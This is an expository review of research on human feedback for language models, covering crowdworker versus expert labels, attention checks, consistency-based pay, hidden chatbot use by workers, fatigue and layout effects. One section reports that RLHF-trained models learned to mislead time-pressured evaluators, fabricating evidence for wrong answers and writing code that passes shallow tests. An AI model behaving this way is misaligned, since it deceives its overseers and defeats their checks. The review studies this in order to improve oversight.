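The best evidence in Jha's paper that experts and crowdworkers differ comes from AI judges, which are language models that compare answers in place of people. Jha tested two models from the Qwen family and one from Google, and all three matched the crowdworkers more often than the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. If the two groups were interchangeable, an AI judge should match both about equally often, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce any of these differences.

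Those figures cover only the items on which a judge chose the same answer after Jha swapped the answers' order. Across all items, the leads shrank to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and for two of the three judges the range of uncertainty reached zero. All three tests also relied on the same human labels, so a quirk in those labels would have affected every judge.

One possible explanation is that the crowd's labels contained less random error and so were easier to match. Jha first favoured this explanation but later withdrew it. If it were right, the steadiest judges should have leaned towards the crowd most, but they leaned least. Jha also suggests that the models may have learned crowdworkers' tastes, since companies often train models on crowdworkers' preferences. Jha had no information about the training data with which to test this.

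Other choices affected the judges much more than the pool did. Swapping the order of the answers reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of items. When Jha changed only one judge's reply format, the judge gave the same verdict on just 47% of items. A developer who reports how often an AI judge agrees with humans should specify which humans and describe the judge's setup.

None of this shows whether the experts or the crowdworkers were right. Many MultiPref disagreements are about qualities such as length and format, which a degree doesn't make someone better qualified to judge. Researchers need items with verified answers to find out when non-experts make mistakes.

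### Confident wording and factual errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers judge answers that the researchers could check themselves. The workers were native English speakers recruited on Prolific, with perfect approval ratings from earlier tasks. One group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, while another marked whether it contained particular kinds of error, such as a factual mistake or an unjustified refusal. Refusals lowered the overall scores most. Factual errors lowered them much less, so factual errors could easily go unnoticed in a dataset containing only overall preferences.

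The researchers then varied how the answers sounded by giving the models hidden instructions to write with either authority or caution. They asked workers to mark errors as before and, for comparison, carefully checked 300 answers for each kind of error themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more when the answer sounded confident.

Cautious answers had the opposite effect. Workers marked more factual errors in them than in ordinary answers, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The workers seem to have judged accuracy partly by tone. In the painkiller example, a long answer that confidently states the wrong dose would sound more reliable, and the error would lower its overall score only slightly.

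Plain inattention is an unlikely explanation. The researchers included some answers that belonged to a different question, and workers rated them below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. However, a worker could notice such a mismatch without checking facts such as dates. Workers also rated the misplaced answers as less factual, although an off-topic statement can still be true. Their poor overall impression of these answers apparently affected their judgement of the facts.

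This experiment comes closer than MultiPref to showing what non-experts miss, but it doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. The "experts" were the three researchers, who knew what they were testing and had reason to check carefully. Their advantage may have come from time and motivation as much as from knowledge. A crowdworker with as much time and a search engine might have caught many of the same errors.

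### Qualified people with too little time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people who had relevant skills but limited time. They hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge a model's answers about long passages. Each evaluator had three minutes to decide which of two possible answers was correct and could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). For programming, they hired ten computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could write tests and run the program.

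All the items had known answers. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers to questions about the passages, and a large set of tests showed whether each program worked. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for answers human evaluators would probably approve. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers more often and made more mistakes:

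| Task and source of the reward | Wrong judgments before training | Wrong judgments after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, a reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Each question about a passage had two possible answers, so evaluators who guessed would be wrong about half the time. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after one kind of training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, which is worse than guessing. The trained models had learned to invent or select evidence for a wrong answer and to argue for it consistently.

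In a pilot study, the programmers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The programming model's reward was based on a similarly small set of simple tests, and the model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed on harder cases. The students could all program, but a few quick tests weren't enough to expose these errors.

Wen and colleagues call their evaluators experts but did not compare them with non-experts, and everyone worked under the same limits. The experiment therefore can't show how much a stronger qualification would have helped. It does show that a qualified person under time pressure can approve wrong answers at a high rate, and that training a model to win approval can make this worse.

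### Degrees as a stand-in for expertise

Sorting people by degree can put them in the wrong group, although a degree is easier to check than whether someone will judge an item correctly. Alfter, Lindström Tiedemann and Volodina (2022), in *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions*, asked learners of Swedish, professionals who taught or studied Swedish as a second language, and three specialists in the European scale of language levels to judge which Swedish phrases were hardest. Nine of the 27 learners had a doctorate, as did nine of the 23 professionals. Selecting experts by doctorate alone would have put a third of the learners in the expert group.

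The groups' rankings of the phrases were also very similar. For verb phrases, the correlation between learners and the main group of professionals was 0.93, higher than the 0.85 between those professionals and the three specialists. The professionals' rankings also correlated more with the learners' than with the specialists' for the other two kinds of phrase. Having learned the language may have been as useful here as knowing how to teach it. Each person also had to pick only the easiest and hardest of four phrases, which is less demanding than assigning each phrase to an official level. The result may not apply to questions that most people lack the facts to answer.

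Some researchers use the word "expert" even more loosely. In *PO-EMO* (Haider, Eger and colleagues, 2020), the experts who judged emotion in poetry were three university students of linguistics or literature. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was roughly 0.3 to 0.5 at first. It rose to about 0.6 to 0.8 for the two who continued, after the researchers told them to follow an agreed set of labelled poems when in doubt. Their qualifications hadn't changed, so the higher agreement came from a shared standard.

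Even a degree in the right field can be a poor guide to who can judge an item. A physiotherapist with a graduate degree may never have calculated a drug dose for a child, while a paediatric nurse without one might do it every day. To choose between them, a developer could give both a few dosing questions with known answers, under the time limit they would face on the job.

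## Measuring attention: checks, repeated items, response times and hidden use of AI

Dosing questions with known answers would test both a nurse's knowledge and her attention. If she got one wrong, the developer couldn't tell whether she didn't know the dose or hadn't read the number. To measure attention separately, developers need items that require no special knowledge.

### What attention checks catch

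An attention check is an item whose correct response is obvious to anyone who reads it. A developer might ask workers to choose between a sensible answer to a question about painkillers and a recipe for soup, or might put an instruction to choose the left-hand answer in the middle of a long prompt. Someone who clicks without reading will pass about half of two-choice checks by chance.

The model of carelessness in *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) helps show what several checks add. In this model, a worker judges a share η (eta) of items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If careful readers always pass a two-choice check, this worker's chance of passing it is (1 + η) / 2.

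| Share of items judged carefully | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing five out of five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3% |
| Half | 75% | 24% |
| 80% | 90% | 59% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Five checks would remove nearly everyone who guesses throughout, but they would keep most workers who guess on a fifth of their items. A developer who required all five answers to be correct would also lose some honest workers who made a single mistake. Experienced workers may learn to recognise the checks and read them carefully while skimming everything else. Attention also changes over a long session, so a check in the first ten minutes is weak evidence of attention in the fourth hour.

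A pass rate depends on the check as well as on the people taking it. If 95% of workers pass on one platform and 85% on another, the first platform may have used an easier check or set a stricter entry requirement. Comparing platforms fairly requires using the same checks in the same task at similar pay.

Attention checks also don't measure expertise. The careful layperson in the painkiller example would reject the soup recipe every time and still choose the answer with the excessive dose. Hosking and colleagues' workers likewise noticed misplaced answers but missed factual errors.

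A known-answer item can be harder than an attention check. For example, it might contain a wrong dose that only someone with medical knowledge would notice. A worker who passes the easy checks but fails the harder items probably lacks knowledge, while one who fails both may not be reading. Developers who report a single "accuracy on test items" don't show which problem a worker has.

### Asking the same question twice

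Many preference items have no known answer, so a test that marks one choice wrong could penalise a legitimate taste.

Liu, Wang and colleagues compare two ways of checking workers on such items. In one, an expert relabels some of a worker's items and the company counts how often the expert and the worker agree. In the other, the company slips some items into the worker's queue a second time and measures self-consistency, or how often the worker repeats the original choice.

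The chance that a worker agrees with the expert depends on how divided people are:

P(agree) = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2)

Here p is the chance that a careful worker prefers answer A, and p_e is the chance that the expert does. If either is close to 50%, the second term is close to zero and a careful worker looks much like someone choosing at random.

For repeated items, the formula is:

P(same choice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

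The symbol δ (delta) allows for careful workers who are torn between two answers and sometimes guess even after reading both. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the expert's preferences are divided in the same way as the workers':

| Item | Careful worker matches the expert | Careful worker repeats own choice | Coin-flipper on either test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% prefer one answer | 52% | 95% | 50% |
| 95% prefer one answer | 90.5% | 95% | 50% |

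On the close call, the careful worker agrees with an expert only two percentage points more often than the coin-flipper does. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated how many labels an expert would have to check in four real preference datasets. In three of them, the expert would need to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per worker to reduce the risk of misjudging someone to a reasonable level, even with an ideal test. If a worker produces 1,000 labels a week, the company would need to check a few hundred of them every week, and might as well pay the expert to do the labelling. The fourth dataset needed far fewer checks because most of its comparisons had a clear winner.

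The case for repeated items assumes that the 95% in the table is the same in both rows. This is plausible if each person has a firm preference, so that in a 60–40 split six people in ten always choose A and the other four always choose B. But the same split could arise if every person chose A 60% of the time. Each worker would then repeat a choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), however carefully she read, and self-consistency would fail on the items for which it is supposed to replace the expert.

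The formula also leaves out lapses on the second reading. If a worker flips a coin on a random fifth of items in each round, she reads 64% of repeated items carefully both times. Even with δ at zero, she would give the same answer twice on 82% of repeated items, while the formula predicts 90%. A company that relied on the formula would think her more careless than she is.

Repeated items can't detect some kinds of carelessness. A worker who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent without reading a word. A layperson who picks the same wrong dose both times is also consistent. Swapping the order of the answers exposes workers who always click on the left, but not those who always pick the longer answer.

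### Paying for consistent answers

A company can use the same repeated items to set pay. Liu, Wang and colleagues model a worker who decides how careful to be, finds extra care increasingly tiring and dislikes uncertain income. The company sees only how many of the repeated items received the same label twice, not how careful the worker is.

One scheme pays a base wage plus a bonus if the worker is consistent on enough items. Another raises pay in proportion to the share of consistent labels. Suppose there are 20 repeated items and the bonus requires 18 matches. A fully careful worker who repeats 95% of choices would miss the bonus by chance about 8% of the time. Someone who guesses on a fifth of items, and so matches 86% of the time under the formula, would earn it about 45% of the time. Proportional pay has no such threshold, so chance affects their earnings less.

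The proofs compare the company's position with an ideal in which it could observe care directly, and show how the shortfall shrinks as the number of repeated items, n, grows. Under proportional pay it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and no payment scheme can achieve a faster rate. Under the bonus it shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Quadrupling the number of repeated items cuts the shortfall to about a quarter under proportional pay, but only to a little under half under the bonus. An earlier result favoured bonuses, but it assumed that workers could choose from only a few fixed levels of effort.

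All of this assumes that careless workers choose at random. Once pay depends on consistency, the easiest way to earn it is to follow a fixed rule, such as always choosing the longer answer. The model doesn't include workers who do this. Its payment results are proofs and calculations based on assumed costs and tastes, and a trial with real workers could turn out differently if they found this shortcut.

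### How often people contradict themselves

Data can partly answer whether careful people repeat their choices. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for contradictory scores in the PRISM dataset, where people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used software to find similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

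| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Typical person's own share of inconsistent pairs (median) | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The PRISM figures should be treated with caution. In a robustness check in the same paper, at the same similarity threshold, there are 43,933 PRISM pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of them are inconsistent. Similar prompts can also receive answers of different quality, so a person who scores them differently isn't necessarily being inconsistent. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 involved the same answer to the same prompt, and 44 of those came from the same model.

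Those 44 are the clearest contradictions, with an average gap of 35 points. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 89 and then 15 to the same correct explanation of whether you can bury a geocache. But Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because the scores conflicted, so the cases can't show how often people contradict themselves when they rate the same item again.

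The researchers sorted the 44 cases by probable cause. They attributed 25 to "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for answers that people give when they have no opinion. In a 1964 study, Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers. The researchers attributed another 14 cases to "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever strikes them at the time. For example, one person rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, and may have seen it as balanced on one day and evasive on another.

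Only four cases were classified as measurement failures, a category that includes inattention. In one, the model only repeated the user's question, and the person scored this reply 47 and later 1. The reply served as an accidental attention check, and the 47 suggests that the person hadn't read it.

The sorting can't really separate inattention from having no opinion. The researchers reasoned that nobody has a settled view about a greeting, so they classed wildly different scores for one as non-attitudes. But someone clicking through greetings without looking would give the same scores. All 18 inconsistencies on generic content were classed as non-attitudes largely because the type of content helped decide the category. The researchers argue that people who pass attention checks also give inconsistent answers, but they provide no figures.

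A better test would vary the time or the stakes. If a worker became consistent when paid to slow down, inattention probably caused the earlier inconsistency. A worker who still gave different answers after reading closely may have had no firm preference, and a "no preference" option would record that judgment more accurately than a forced choice.

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the researchers instead compared pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. The same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons across three such pairs. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about executives' education and 24.2% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated one of the reactor requests 100 and the other 0.

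The two reactor prompts used different technical terms, and the average rating was 15 points lower for the second, so many workers evidently thought it less dangerous. Someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor could read both prompts attentively and not see that they ask for much the same thing. The inconsistency may therefore come from a lack of expertise. The prompts may also differ more than they seem to, since a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

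In a follow-up survey of 15 people, two (about 13%) gave inconsistent scores to reworded prompts.

### Whom a consistency filter removes

The most striking claim in the paper is that removing highly inconsistent workers reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The measure behind it is different from the 15-point gap. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each worker and theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculated how widely the ratings varied and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same worker's ratings:

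inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / expected variance in a random set of the same size

A ratio near 1 means that a worker's ratings within a theme are as scattered as a random selection of her ratings. "High inconsistency" means a ratio above the median, so it applies to half the workers. The paper's closing discussion describes the filter as removing "only the most inconsistent annotators", which makes the filter sound much narrower than it is.

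The ratio can also make good judgment look like inconsistency. Suppose five privacy prompts range from a question about a chief executive's university to a request for a child's home address. One worker rates them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95, and another rates them 90, 90, 95, 85 and 90. If a random set of five ratings from either worker would have a variance of about 1,200, the first worker's ratio is about 0.98 and the second's is about 0.01. The first worker would be classed as highly inconsistent, although she never contradicted herself and was the only one to distinguish the harmless prompt from the dangerous one.

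Workers below the median rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than workers above it. The abstract wrongly presents this gap as the amount by which filtering shifts the average rating. If both halves supplied about the same number of ratings, removing the more lenient half would raise the overall average by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

To count reversed verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five workers for each prompt and took a majority vote, with a rating of 50 separating harmful from harmless. Compared with draws from all the workers, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the low-inconsistency half and on 11 when they drew only from the high-inconsistency half. The paper doesn't show how these counts produce 18.6%. They add up to 28, which would be about 18.6% of 150 prompts. If that is the calculation, removing the inconsistent half changed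 about 11% of verdicts, and the rest of the 18.6% came from keeping only that half.

Some of these changes would happen with any filter. On a prompt where ratings cluster around 50, removing a random half of the workers can change the result of the vote. The paper doesn't compare its filter with random removal, so the number of reversals due to inconsistency is unknown.

The filter tends to remove lenient workers, since the inconsistency ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with a worker's average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias in unstable judgments, but it could also arise when judgments are stable. A strict worker who rates nearly every risky prompt close to 100 has little room for variation within a theme, whereas a worker who considers only some of those prompts harmful will give more varied ratings. A developer who drops the second worker as unreliable unintentionally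 makes the dataset stricter.

Age, education, income, political views and other traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. This offers some reassurance that a filter wouldn't remove one demographic group, but a filter could still remove a minority opinion that is spread evenly across all groups.

Repeating identical items would be fairer, because a worker with unusual views can pass by answering consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of items, at least 20 items apart, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per worker. That is enough to catch someone who guesses throughout, but too few to detect small differences in consistency, since a worker whose true consistency is 80% could easily score from 60% to 95% on 20 items. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent workers would produce a better reward model.

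### What a fast answer means

Platforms can record how long a worker spends on each task at no extra cost, and at the extremes this is a good measure of attention. Two 300-word answers take an ordinary reader more than two minutes, so a worker who compares fifty such pairs in ten minutes can't be reading them in full.

A single quick answer is harder to interpret, because an attentive worker can reject a reply in seconds if its first line names the wrong president. Research on decision-making has found that people often choose faster when their preference is stronger. Kaufmann and colleagues used this finding to build a training method called ResponseRank. It ranks choices by speed only within groups, such as one worker's own choices, because some people read faster than others. It then trains the reward model to put a wider gap between the scores of two answers when the worker chose quickly.

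Discarding the fastest answers would therefore remove some of the clearest preferences. In simulations designed so that faster answers reflected stronger preferences, ResponseRank needed 61 to 83% as much data to match a standard model that used the choices alone. These results show what response times could add if people behaved that way.

Response times from real workers didn't help on MultiPref. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that this was because workers also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge separate qualities and give reasons, so the recorded time covered much more than the choice. Agreement among the four workers on each item was a better guide to preference strength, and using it raised the score on an independent test of reward models by 3 points. Researchers can't tell from response time alone whether a worker hurried or had an easy item, or whether a worker thought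 carefully or just left the page open.

### Workers who hand the job to a language model

Since chatbots became common, unusually fast work may also mean that a worker pasted the task into one and submitted its answer. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of language model use by crowdworkers. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30 to 40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text. By 2025, in the other study, 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. The two studies used different methods, so their figures don't show whether the practice became more or less common.

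Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for. These figures count researchers, and the share of workers who use language models could be very different. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

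The 44 researchers relied mostly on impressions to judge whether workers had used AI. Twenty-eight cited a writing style typical of AI, and the same number cited unusually fast completion. About a third had noticed close similarities between different workers' answers. Only five used automatic detectors, which become much less reliable when someone rephrases the AI's text or combines it with their own. Nine researchers had the firmest evidence, because their workers had told them they used AI.

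Most of the 44 researchers had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions. Of those, about two-thirds warned workers not to use AI, and 19 used attention checks. A worker who pastes the whole item into a language model will usually pass such checks, because the model processes every word. Ten researchers disabled copying and pasting, which makes cheating more tedious but can't stop someone from photographing the screen. In follow-up work in 2025, Veselovsky and colleagues found that such measures reduce the use of language models but don't end it.

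These figures all concern written answers, so they are most relevant to instruction-tuning data. If a worker copies a demonstration from a chatbot, the new model is trained to imitate that chatbot, including its errors. AI use is harder to detect in preference labels because the worker submits only a click, which has no recognisable style. The developer has little evidence except timing and patterns across many items.

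Hidden use of AI can make preference data look better by raising agreement between workers. If 60% of people prefer answer A on an item, two people choosing independently will agree 52% of the time. If 35% of workers instead ask the same language model, which always picks A, the share of labels for A rises to 74% and agreement between two workers rises to 62%. A developer might attribute the higher agreement to better training or clearer guidelines, although 35% of the workers contributed no judgment of their own.

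If the model prefers B instead, A's share falls to 39%, so the majority favours the answer that most people like less. Agreement stays at 52%, so it cannot be used to detect this change.

Repeated items are also a poor check for hidden use of AI, because a model will often give the same verdict twice. Swapping the order of the answers the second time might catch some copying, since the AI judges in Jha's tests often changed their verdict when the order changed. Copying could also explain why those judges matched MultiPref's crowdworkers more closely than they matched its experts, but nobody has shown that the crowdworkers consulted similar models.

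Developers can look for labels copied from a language model, even without knowing the correct labels, by having popular models label the same items. They can then take the items on which a model chose A and check whether two workers still tend to agree about which ones deserve B. Workers who judge independently should still tend to agree, because they respond to the same flaws in the answers. If the workers' agreement disappears once the developer accounts for the model's choice, it may have come only from the model. This check requires many items and a good guess about which model the workers used.

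The harm from copying depends on why the developer asked a person. If a layperson checks the painkiller dose with a reliable chatbot and then rejects the excessive one, her label is better than it would have been without help, but the developer could have asked the chatbot directly for much less money. If the item is about which tone people find kinder, a copied answer is useless, because the developer was paying to learn what a person thinks.

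## Task familiarity: training, practice and drift

During a labelling project, a worker probably learns little about drug doses but becomes more familiar with the task. In the first days she learns how to apply the guidelines to a friendly answer that gives the wrong dose. By the end of a long shift she is tired and reads less of each answer. If the instructions include a model answer that ends by sending a parent to a pharmacist, she may start ending all her own answers that way.

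Learning the guidelines should improve a worker's output, and fatigue should make it worse. Copying an example answer makes her answers more uniform, which the developer may or may not want. All three can happen in the same week, so simply comparing her early and late work shows only their combined effect.

### A year of feedback

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two worker pools on a demanding writing job at IBM from May 2024 to May 2025. The workers produced conversations for testing retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a chatbot looks up passages and bases its answer on them. At each turn a worker wrote a question, checked which passages were relevant, searched for more, and then corrected the chatbot's draft answer.

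Seven workers belonged to the same company as the researchers. They earned an hourly wage and could ask the researchers questions by message or video call. Another 40 worked for an outside labelling company, which paid them for each accepted conversation. Their questions and the researchers' feedback went through an intermediary, who decided what to pass on.

In a pilot, both pools wrote conversations that the chatbot handled too easily. The researchers rewrote the training slides, added examples, and built hints and a final checklist into the software. The internal workers also had meetings and another small trial with immediate feedback.

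| Average per conversation | External, pilot | Internal, pilot | External, later | Internal, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Answers the worker edited | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |
| Different relevant passages per turn | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

Both pools improved on these measures, which reflect how hard a conversation is for the chatbot, not whether the final answers are right. The internal workers ended up with more than twice as many passages per conversation as the other pool, but their conversations were also much longer. Per turn, they had 2.3 passages, compared with 1.7 for the other pool.

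The internal workers then reviewed conversations from both pools and repaired some. They accepted 87% of the conversations from their own pool and 69% of those from the external pool, even though the labelling company had already rejected 309 of its workers' 800 conversations. If the reviewed conversations were typical, only about 42% of the external pool's work would have passed both checks. The reviewers also accepted 72% of a set written by a language model alone, though those conversations drew on fewer passages.

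A survey in February 2025 came closest to separating the effects of practice from those of feedback. The researchers asked workers the order in which they did the steps of a turn. All seven internal workers gave the order in the guidelines, with the passages before the answer. Of the ten external respondents who had each made more than 100 conversations, three did not, so evidently nobody had corrected them even after that much practice.

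Rosenthal and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the pools to feedback, but acknowledge that their study was not controlled. Pay could explain some of it, since external workers earned more by finishing sooner. Most external workers said they needed less than 45 minutes per conversation, while every internal worker reported at least 45. Most internal workers had also done this kind of work for at least five years, while most external respondents had done it for less than three.

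The reviewers may also have favoured their own pool. To check this, the researchers looked at automatic warnings about problems such as too few passages. They found at least one warning on 74% of the external conversations that reviewers rejected, but also on 60% of those they accepted. The reviewers could have repaired many of the accepted ones, but the gap is small enough that personal preference may also have affected their decisions. The published figures are averages for each pool in each phase, so they don't show how quickly any one person learned.

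### Workers new to InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues compared their regular team with the group that had not taken the screening test, whom they called held-out workers because they had produced none of the training data. The held-out workers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, about as often as the regular team did. InstructGPT had therefore not just learned the particular tastes of the people who trained it.

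The comparison provides less evidence about familiarity. The held-out workers agreed with one another more than the workers who produced the training data did, which suggests that high agreement doesn't require long practice at producing such data. But the groups also differed in screening, and screening and practice could have had opposite effects on agreement. Agreement also depends on the items, and only a comparison on the same items would remove that influence.

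Familiarity may even have put the regular team at a disadvantage because, unlike the held-out workers, they had to drop the helpfulness-first rule from training when they did the final evaluations.

### Tiring and drifting

Tiredness is easiest to measure on simple items with known answers. In the CIFAR-10H dataset, 2,571 crowdworkers sorted small photographs into categories, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) identifies 18 workers (0.7%) whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their session. Each worker labelled only about 200 images, so chance alone would produce a few such drops.

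One worker's accuracy rose over the first images, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then fell and partly recovered. Comparing the first and second halves of the session would miss the early learning. The researchers chose this worker for the shape of the curve, so we can't infer from this case how common the pattern is. Comparing two long answers is more tiring than recognising a frog in an image, so the decline could be steeper in that task.

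Without known answers to check labels against, researchers look for indirect signs of inattention. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracks how many times in a row each of three workers gave the same label. The average run rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. Kappa fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became more common. The paper treats the runs as a symptom of "autopilot", or labelling without thinking.

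A change in the texts could produce the same signs. If three labels are equally common and come in random order, the average run of identical labels is 1.5 labels long. If one label rises to 60% and the others fall to 20% each, the average run grows to about 1.8, even when everyone reads carefully. Kappa also tends to fall when one label dominates. To rule this out, the researchers would need to show that the mix of texts stayed the same.

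Randomizing the order of items and hiding some repeats among them makes drift easier to see. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) did both when two people marked which uses of a stock contrast in research papers they found annoying. On 80 hidden repeats, one person kept the original label 61 times and the other 67 times. The second person's rate of "annoying" labels on papers from 2026 rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day, but was flat within each batch. This looks more like a shift in standards between sittings than gradual fatigue.

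Showing items in random order doesn't stop such a shift, but it spreads the effect over all kinds of item. The overall share of "annoying" labels would still be unreliable, but a comparison between two kinds of paper would be safer.

Preference data could contain similar shifts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a framework to audit for them and traces how they might pass into a reward model, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is.

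### Order and layout

A worker's standard can also shift because of the items she has just seen. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one worker noticed that after several consecutive highly subjective texts, the next seemed more objective than it otherwise might have. This is one person's impression, but the paper cites similar findings on emotion, product reviews and, from Beck and colleagues in 2024, hate speech and offensive language. A preference worker who has just read five bad answers might likewise rate a mediocre one too highly.

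Layout matters too. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 Prolific workers to five versions of one task. Everyone read the same definitions and examples and marked whether tweets contained offensive language or hate speech. Three workers labeled each of the 3,000 tweets in each version.

| Version of the task | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
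|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Versions were assigned at random, so differences between the workers are unlikely to explain the differences in labels. The single screen, which the researchers suspect is the most common design, produced the fewest positive labels of either kind. On a test set that pooled all five versions, classifiers trained on each version's labels ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% in balanced accuracy for offensive language (the average of their accuracy on offensive and other tweets).

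In the last two versions, workers answered one question for up to 50 tweets, then the other question for the same tweets. They labelled 54.4% of tweets offensive when that question came second, compared with 59.0% when it came first. Kern and colleagues suggest that tiredness may have lowered the quality of the second round. But these workers had also just judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech, and ordinary rudeness may have seemed mild by comparison. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

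Because results can differ by several points between layouts, a developer who redesigns the screen halfway through a project, as IBM's researchers did when they added hints, could easily mistake the effect of the new design for improvement from practice.

### Habits from the instructions

Examples in the guidelines teach workers what the developer wants, but workers may also copy features that the developer never meant to require. The main evidence comes from older datasets of questions for testing language models. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 of them and found that the most common wording in each set of instructions appeared, on average, in 73% of the example questions and about 60% of the questions that workers then wrote. In one dataset, QUOREF, 36% of the examples asked for the name of a person or thing in much the same words, as did nearly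 60% of the workers' questions.

Some of this would happen without examples, because "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. The researchers therefore asked ten graduate students to write questions from two sets of instructions, one with the examples and one without. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions with examples and 38% without. For the name pattern, the figures were 32% and 8%. The test was small and the writers weren't crowdworkers, but it suggests that the examples themselves had an effect.

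The copying also affected what models learned. When the researchers trained a small model only on questions with the common pattern, its average score was 55.9 on test questions of the same kind and 42.2 on the rest. For a larger model, the gap was only 4.5 points. A developer who gave the same instructions to the workers writing test questions could overestimate how well a model handles questions from the public.

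An example can influence a worker from her first item, so the habit of following examples doesn't need practice to develop. Practice could strengthen or weaken the habit, but Parmar and colleagues compared whole datasets, which can't show which it does.

### Habits of prolific writers

Workers also bring their own habits, which matter most when a few people write most of a dataset. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested this on three older datasets. In one, OpenBookQA, 84 workers wrote 5,457 multiple-choice questions, and one worker wrote 24% of them.

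A model trained to identify the writer of each question scored 0.8 out of 1 for one worker. Giving a question-answering model the writer's identity raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%. The researchers then held out the questions written by groups of five less active writers, trained the model on everyone else's questions, and tested it on the held-out ones. Accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random sample of the same size.

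Those five writers might simply have written harder questions. Geva and colleagues tested this for the most prolific writers by moving 10 to 30% of a writer's questions into the training set, keeping its size constant. If the questions were just hard, adding these examples should have made little difference. But accuracy on the writer's other questions rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, in OpenBookQA and another dataset, CommonsenseQA. It barely changed in a third, MNLI, which had over 400,000 examples from 380 workers, with the work spread more evenly.

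InstructGPT's demonstrations look more like OpenBookQA in this respect. Each contractor supplied about 320 prompts and answers on average. These were less varied than that number suggests, because Ouyang and colleagues made several training examples from a single written instruction by attaching different sets of sample answers. Researchers don't seem to have repeated the 2019 test on instruction-tuning data, though it would require little more than worker identifiers.

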